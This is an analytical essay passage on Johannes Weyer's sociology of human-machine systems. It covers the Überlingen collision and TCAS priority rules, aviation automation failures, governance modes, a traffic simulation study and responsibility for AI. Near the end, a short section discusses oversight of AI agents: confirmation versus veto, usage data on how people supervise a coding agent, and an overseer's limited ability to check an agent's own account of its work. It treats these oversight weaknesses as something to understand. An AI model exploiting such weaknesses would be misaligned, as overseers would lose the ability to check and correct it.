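One remedy would be to connect TCAS to the autopilot, so that the aircraft avoids a collision without the crew. Weyer argues that this would only move the boundary between people and machines, because someone must still decide whether a situation is routine or an emergency and which mode of control suits it. A trained pilot can do this in a partly automated aircraft, but in a fully automatic one, software engineers have done it in advance by programming the conditions under which the aircraft changes mode. These engineers must foresee critical situations, usually without practical experience of flying, and Weyer thinks they can find out whether they were right only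 from incidents and accidents. He concludes that there is no way to eliminate human decisions "unless machines are able to reproduce themselves".

TCAS is a good example of people making the relevant choice years in advance, when they design a system. Its designers assumed that crews would not manoeuvre against a resolution advisory. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if the situation changed, but it did not do so when the Tupolev descended along with the Boeing, and in 2005 Weyer could find no explanation. The later software revision suggests that the conditions for a reversal were too narrow for such a case.

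But it matters a great deal who judges and when. The instructor in the Tupolev had seconds, incomplete information and a controller repeating an order that was wrong for that moment. Engineers have years, can try out a rule in simulated encounters and can change it if it fails. Weyer exaggerates when he treats accidents as their only way to learn, although they often do learn from accidents which encounters to simulate. His condition about machines that reproduce themselves is also stricter than necessary. Software that writes and tests other software would already take over part of the engineers' judgement, even if people still chose its purpose. The claim that human decisions cannot be eliminated is therefore mostly true, but it is no argument against automating a particular choice, since moving a decision out of a cockpit can give the people who make it more time to get it right.

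### One controller and a dead telephone

Weyer lists several causes that have little to do with smart machines. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, had two controllers on duty that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller worked at two desks with different radio frequencies and radar scales. He did not know that the visual alarm for approaching aircraft was off because technicians were changing the system. The alarm would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

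The main telephone lines were off as well, and the backup line had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to reach Zurich. He did not consider a general warning on the emergency frequency, because the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first. Skyguide accepted the report's criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

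Any of several small changes in Zurich would probably have prevented the accident. The BFU calculates that an order to descend by 21:33:49, one minute earlier than the actual one, would have kept the aircraft properly apart, and TCAS would have issued no advisory. The concept of a hybrid system isn't needed to explain why an organisation with tired staff left one man with too much to do. Accordingly, in 2005 Weyer called TCAS one cause among others. By 2008 he had shifted his emphasis to contradictory forms of control, which he named as the deeper reason for the confusion.

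The best evidence for this later emphasis comes from Japan, where a similar encounter occurred seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then commanded it to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's order, while a DC-10 descended on the command of its own TCAS. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision by last-moment manoeuvres that seriously injured nine people on the 747. The FAA's account mentions no maintenance work or telephone failure, and the controller had received a conflict alert. Yet both aircraft descended for the same reason as at Überlingen. The failures in Zurich explain why the two aircraft there came so close, but the last safeguard then failed because of the conflict over whether the controller or TCAS had authority.

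### What a priority rule solved

The authorities responded mainly by giving TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. In July 2002 Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, issued a bulletin headed "Follow the RA!" (resolution advisory). In October BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS whatever the controller said before, during or after the advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its procedures accordingly, with effect from 27 November 2003. It stressed that crews must follow an advisory and not manoeuvre against it, and required airlines to cover collision avoidance in their operations manuals.

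A later version of the software, 7.1, published in June 2008, allows reversals in more situations in which two aircraft chase each other up or down. It also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had occasionally responded to the old wording by manoeuvring in the wrong direction. The revision bears on Weyer's argument because accidents prompted it, but American and European specialists tested it extensively before publication rather than waiting for another accident to test it.

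Weyer wrote in 2005 that one could rely on a controller or on decentralised coordination between aircraft, but "you cannot do both at once". BFU answers that there is no contradiction once a resolution advisory takes priority. BFU has the better argument, because the controller is in charge until an advisory comes, and TCAS is then in charge until the danger has passed, so a pilot who knows the rule no longer has to decide which to trust.

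Weyer suggested a data link that shows the controller the pilots' TCAS instructions. The BFU also recommended this, and it should reduce contradictory orders. But it might not have saved anyone at Überlingen, because the investigators were not certain that the controller could have found and transmitted a better order in time, even if he had recognised that both aircraft were descending. The priority rule needs no further message in an emergency, which is a considerable advantage when the radio is busy.

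The rule leaves some judgement to pilots. In the BFU's wording, a pilot should follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and only the pilot can assess that at the time. The rule also works only if crews everywhere know it and trust others to follow it. In 2008 the FAA still found it necessary to send operators a notice titled "Fly the RA". But these are ordinary problems of training and trust, and much easier than the choice the Tupolev crew faced. The priority rule confirms Weyer's view that judgement moves to the people who design a system, but it also removes most of the dilemma he thought had no solution.

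### When the machine is wrong

In 2022 Weyer returned to aviation with cases in which the machine itself caused much of the trouble. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, sends the pilot's commands to a computer, which calculates the settings and keeps the aircraft within fixed limits. In Weyer's account, an A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992 while flying automatically, without its pilots realising what was happening. At Warsaw in September 1993, the system blocked actions that would normally have let the pilots regain control of the situation. He contrasts these crashes with a landing attempt at Hamburg in March 2008, when a crew narrowly averted an accident in a storm. By then Airbus allowed pilots to switch off the automation briefly and fly by hand.

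None of these crews had to choose between two advisers. The Strasbourg pilots did not know there was anything to decide, and the designers had already made the decision for the crew at Warsaw. These cases are therefore little help in understanding second-order decisions, but they support Weyer's point about designers. They also illustrate what engineers call mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of which program is controlling the aircraft.

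Weyer goes further and calls Airbus's strategy of extreme automation a failure. Yet he also writes that the on-board computer has undoubtedly made flying safer and has prevented or resolved many critical situations. We cannot tell from a handful of crashes whether automation has done more harm than good, because nobody investigates the flights on which the computer corrected a mistake.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a stronger case. Boeing fitted an old design with larger engines and mounted them further forward, which gave the aircraft additional lift. To compensate, it added a program called MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's trim (its balance in flight) in the background. When MCAS received false signals, it repeatedly destabilised the aircraft and counteracted the pilots' attempts to correct it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Weyer blames Boeing for not telling pilots that the system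 was on board, how it worked or how to turn it off in an emergency.

This secrecy also limits what one can learn by asking users, as Weyer did in surveys of drivers (with Fink and Adelt, 2015) and pilots (2016). Users can only report whether they trust the systems they know about, such as a plane's autopilot.

The 737 MAX accidents also show why aviation authorities could not turn the lesson of Überlingen into a general rule that pilots should obey the machine. At Überlingen, TCAS issued the right commands, and both aircraft would have been safe if both crews had followed them. MCAS acted on false data, and the pilots needed to overrule it, which required knowing that it existed and where to switch it off.

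## Central control, self-organisation and the oversight of autonomous AI

The controller in Zurich and the TCAS units over Überlingen worked on opposite principles, and Weyer built a more general theory on the clash between them. He calls the way people or devices coordinate the parts of a system its governance mode. Under central control, one body has an overview and tells the participants what to do. Under decentralised self-organisation, the participants adjust to one another based on what they can see locally, and an order emerges that nobody planned. In *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* (2006), Weyer argued that smart technology also permits other arrangements.

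Weyer took the most important of them from Gene Rochlin, whose book *Trapped in the Net* traces how computers changed the running of organisations. In the 1950s and 1960s, mainframes suited top-down planning. Personal computers then gave individual users more freedom, but networks took much of it away again. Headquarters could now control a decentralised system centrally by collecting data from every unit in real time and intervening directly at any level, which Rochlin calls micro-management. As Weyer and Reineke report, Rochlin blamed the constant pursuit of efficiency rather than the computers. He feared that organisations would lose the slack they need to react to surprises.

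Road traffic shows the differences. In the fully central version that Weyer described in 2008, drivers report their destinations and travel times in advance, and a computer gives each of them a slot on the road. With self-organisation, each driver's navigation device finds a way round a jam, and the diverted traffic soon blocks a residential street. With central control of a decentralised system, drivers pick their own routes, but a control centre gathers live data from their cars, works out where jams are forming and sends back recommendations.

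### The double trap

Weyer feared that society could go wrong in either direction, and called this the double trap. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Self-organising systems produce effects that nobody planned, and some of these are harmful.
2. Once such a system is out of control, nobody has a reliable way to recapture it.
3. To prevent the harm, someone has to connect the parts to a network of controls.
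4. Controls that work tend to become total, and then they destroy self-organisation and the learning that goes with it.

So society risks losing either its control over these systems or the benefits of leaving them alone. The first premise is hard to dispute, since traffic jams are an example of it. The second is too strong for roads, where the police can close a street, but it is more plausible for a technology that millions of people already own.

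The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Weyer supports it with Rochlin's case studies, which include companies, computer trading and the military, and with his own example of road slots. A slot system works only if drivers cannot use slots that belong to someone else, so the centre has to monitor every car in real time. Weyer calls this totalitarian control. But the system needs such control because it guarantees a free road, and a few cheats are enough to break that guarantee. A system that aimed only to reduce jams could tolerate drivers who ignored it. Strict control also doesn't have to spread to other parts of life. Pilots have followed binding orders from the ground for decades without controllers gaining power over what they do outside flying.

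Weyer later wrote nearly the opposite of the fourth premise. His chapter in Richter, Drewitz and colleagues (2025), *Zusammenwirken von natürlicher und künstlicher Intelligenz* ("The interplay of natural and artificial intelligence"), discusses the real-time control of traffic and energy systems. He says that this control involves no totalitarian coercion, because people can decide against the recommendations, and that in a way it combines the best of market and state. He cites Rochlin for this mode of control, although Rochlin had described it as a trap.

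A centre that only makes recommendations still needs to know where everybody is, so surveillance can be total even when control is mild. Weyer and Reineke recognised in 2005 that stronger data protection makes such systems work less well. An operator who has the data can also turn recommendations into orders later. Effective control need not become total, but control that relies on live data makes total control easier.

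### Four futures and a fifteen-year experiment

In 2005 Weyer imagined four futures for air safety. Controllers could go on directing traffic from the ground. Aircraft could coordinate entirely among themselves, as American engineers were then planning. One centre could steer a fleet of pilotless aircraft by remote control, much as German railways run their trains. Or airlines, controllers and manufacturers could build a common safety culture and involve the people who operate the system, instead of emphasising only automation. Any of the other three would need such a culture too, so the fourth is not really an alternative. In 2026 controllers still direct airliners, which is closest to the first future, and TCAS, the last safeguard, adds a small element of the second.

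Weyer expected society to learn by trial and error. He and the sociologist Wolfgang Krohn had developed the idea of "society as a laboratory" in the late 1980s. Engineers cannot discover everything about a new technology before they release it, so part of the experiment takes place in public. Other people may get hurt, whereas in an ordinary laboratory the scientists risk being wrong. The experiment also changes the society around the technology. Weyer's example is Latour's study of Louis Pasteur, whose anthrax vaccine worked only after farmers had changed their practices.

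From case studies of aviation, road traffic and military technology, Weyer concluded that a revolutionary technology usually takes about 15 years to work well enough. He expected hybrid systems to take at least that long, and the institutions around them to take longer. TCAS fits this estimate if one counts the 14 years from 1994, when it became compulsory in the United States, to the software revision of 2008, but not if one counts the 26 years from its first test flight in 1982. The figure is a rule of thumb, and it is of little use for a technology like AI, which its makers replace every few months.

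Passengers and pedestrians are part of an experiment they never volunteered for, and it may be impossible to undo. Researchers can do at least some of the experimenting in computer simulations instead.

### Football traffic in Dortmund

Adelt and colleagues tested governance modes on a simulation of the traffic around Dortmund's football stadium before a Saturday match. In each run, about 6,750 cars looked for a parking space. With self-organisation, which they call decentralised coordination, the control centre only watched. With soft control, it recommended routes to car parks that still had room. With hard control, it could also close roads.

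The researchers simulated four types of driver, based on what staff at the real control centre had told them. Obedient drivers follow the signs, thinkers trust only what they see of the traffic, obedient thinkers use both, and stubborn drivers keep to their plan unless a road is closed or a car park is full. The researchers created a realistic mix with 47 per cent stubborn drivers, a more compliant mix with 19 per cent, a more stubborn one with 60 per cent, and a hypothetical one with only obedient drivers. They ran each of the twelve combinations of mode and mix 500 times, for a total of 6,000 runs.

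They used three indicators for the system and two for the drivers. The least obvious is stability, which measures how much the average speed v at critical points changes from one minute to the next over a run of T minutes:

S = 100/(T − 1) × Σ |log(vₜ / vₜ₋₁)|

The logarithm makes a doubling of speed count as much as a halving, and the absolute value stops the two from cancelling out. A low S means steady traffic, which can still be slow, so the researchers also measured speed. The first three columns of figures are averages over the three realistic populations, and the last two are for the more compliant mix alone.

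| Indicator | Self-organisation | Soft control | Hard control | Soft, compliant mix | Hard, compliant mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until all cars are parked (lower is better) | 14,064 | 13,098 | 13,695 | 13,020 | 13,035 |
| Instability S (lower is better) | 10.28 | 8.53 | 8.89 | 5.82 | 9.34 |
| Average speed (higher is better) | 11.06 | 12.47 | 13.97 | 13.50 | 13.28 |
| Average travel time (lower is better) | 795 | 578 | 453 | 467 | 431 |
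| Drivers reaching a preferred car park | 71.4% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

The researchers had expected self-organisation to beat central control, but it did worst on every indicator except the last, where the differences were too small to mean much. They had also expected conflicts between the system's goals and the drivers' goals, but found hardly any.

The study does not show that mixing modes is best in general. Soft control, which the researchers count among the mixed modes, on average parked all the cars soonest and kept traffic steadiest, but hard control gave higher speeds and shorter journeys. Their summary calls soft control with the compliant mix the best combination on all indicators, but their own figures contradict this, since hard control gave shorter travel times with every realistic population. The comparison is also blurred because hard control was itself a mixture,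 as a centre that could close roads could still choose only to recommend a route. The study does show that the right mode depends on the people in the system, since soft control was barely better than no control at keeping traffic steady when many drivers were stubborn.

I would be cautious about the defeat of self-organisation as well.

The simulated drivers could not tell which car parks were full, and in the worst case they drove from one to the next. The experiment therefore tested a lack of information as much as a lack of control, and a parking app might close much of the gap without any control centre. Under soft control, a population of only obedient drivers had longer journeys than the compliant mix (570 against 467), perhaps because they all followed the same recommendation. Adelt and colleagues called for more research on mixed modes. Adelt, Weyer and colleagues later published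 a more general framework for such experiments in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems* (2017).

### What Weyer wrote about AI

In his February 2022 paper, Weyer used "artificial intelligence" in the narrow sense of machine learning, and doubted that it would ever be suitable where safety is critical. Aviation depends on rules that always produce the same response to the same input, whereas a learning system may produce solutions that nobody foresaw. When it makes a mistake, it is often impossible to find out why. Weyer cited a warning from Germany's federal office for information security, which showed that a small alteration to a stop sign can make an AI system misclassify it as a speed limit sign. An aircraft also cannot pull over and switch on its hazard lights when something goes wrong, as a car can.

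He was more hopeful about autonomous cars, which he thought might one day cut Germany's road deaths from about 3,000 a year to around thirty, though he thought the technology was still far from reliable.

Weyer's judgement on cars was already doubtful when he made it. He wrote that, to his knowledge, learning systems were not yet in practical use in road traffic, but he mentioned in the same paper image recognition already in use and the American company Waymo's commercial driverless service. By 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. Weyer's forecast for aviation has held up better. Airliners still carry two pilots, and the EU's aviation safety agency began consulting on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI only in November 2025.

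Part of the disagreement disappears if one separates systems that have finished learning from those that are still learning, a distinction the FAA also makes in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. Weyer's strongest doubts concern the second kind. Engineers can instead train a system, freeze it and test it before putting it into service. Freezing makes the system's behaviour repeatable but does not explain its mistakes.

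Weyer mainly argues that AI makes technology more human-like instead of making people superfluous. Removing the driver from a car shifts the interaction to the passengers and to pedestrians at zebra crossings. He argues that dealing with them takes social skills, including the ability to make oneself understood, and gives the example of Waymo's cars, which explain to passengers what they are about to do. In the 2025 chapter, which he wrote in about 2023, he calls the hope of replacing people completely an illusion.

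Weyer's claim is only partly true. Robotaxis still involve people as passengers and pedestrians, but they have no driver, and taxi drivers can lose their jobs as a result. A machine also doesn't have to resemble a person for people to live with it easily. Trams are easy to live with because they are so predictable. Weyer's thesis fits chatbots, which people address in ordinary language, better than it fits cars.

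### Confirming, vetoing and watching

The automation scale that Johannes Weyer borrowed in 2008 to describe cars and cockpits distinguishes actions that a person must confirm from actions that go ahead unless the person vetoes them. This distinction is useful for the oversight of AI because a distracted person holds up the first kind of action but lets the second through.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly provides for a human veto. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. The article requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border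 uses. For most high-risk systems, the article therefore allows arrangements in which an action goes ahead if the overseer is not paying attention.

People seem to drift towards that arrangement of their own accord. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) examined how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from confirming actions to vetoing them, rather than lost interest. But programmers can usually undo a bad change, so the habit may be sensible for software but dangerous for a medical device. The figures also do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

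An overseer with a veto faces what Weyer called a second-order decision about whether to trust the system. The Tupolev crew had two sources to compare, but someone who sees only an AI agent's own account of its work has nothing to check it against, even if they can stop the agent.

### One agent or many

Weyer's governance modes also suggest what could go wrong when many people use AI agents at once. If each user has a separate agent, the result may resemble a traffic jam that forms even though every driver's device does its job. A single agent for everyone could avoid this by coordinating their requests, but it would be a very pure form of central control, which Weyer also worries about. Whoever ran the agent would decide how to weigh one user's interests against another's, and a better overall result would not show that the weighing was fair.

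### Who is responsible?

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that when people and AI systems produce a result together, responsibility arises within their network and does not belong to any separate member. Their example is Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively and is offered a wristband that measures signs of stress and alerts him before the urge takes over. His therapists know little about how the device processes its data, and they depend on his parents and on the engineers who choose the sensors. Noah cannot fully control what he does.

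Their best argument is that someone can be responsible for an outcome only if they can assess the consequences of an action and control it accordingly, and nobody in Noah's case can do this alone. Blaming the therapist for a badly calibrated sensor would be unfair and would not fix the sensor.

Others reserve full agency, and with it responsibility, for humans. Kropp and Renner cite Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who accept that users, designers and devices produce results together but insist that only the people have intentions. The philosopher Dieter Sturma, whom Weyer discusses in his chapter in Richter and colleagues, holds that only a human being is morally self-determined and can resist purposes set by others. The best argument for this view is practical. People hold one another responsible so that someone will explain what happened, make amends and take more care in future.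 A wristband can do none of this, and if responsibility belongs to the whole network, each person in it can blame the others.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Kropp and Renner concede that people authorise the use of AI and cannot readily delegate responsibility to it. Their reason, that technology cannot change itself, is weak because their own wristband may adjust its thresholds as it learns, but the concession still matters. The gaps in what each person knows show only that several people share the responsibility, not that the device does too.

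They also distinguish responsibility, the duty to see that the right things happen, from accountability, the duty to answer for the outcome afterwards. The difference matters when a company has one AI agent check the work of others. If the check fails and a customer loses money, the customer still needs a person or a company to sue.

Weyer prefers to ask how people and machines work together rather than whether they are equals, which is a good approach for a sociologist. But a court has to decide whether they are equals, and a careful study of how a driver and a car interacted can show only who was in a position to prevent the accident.
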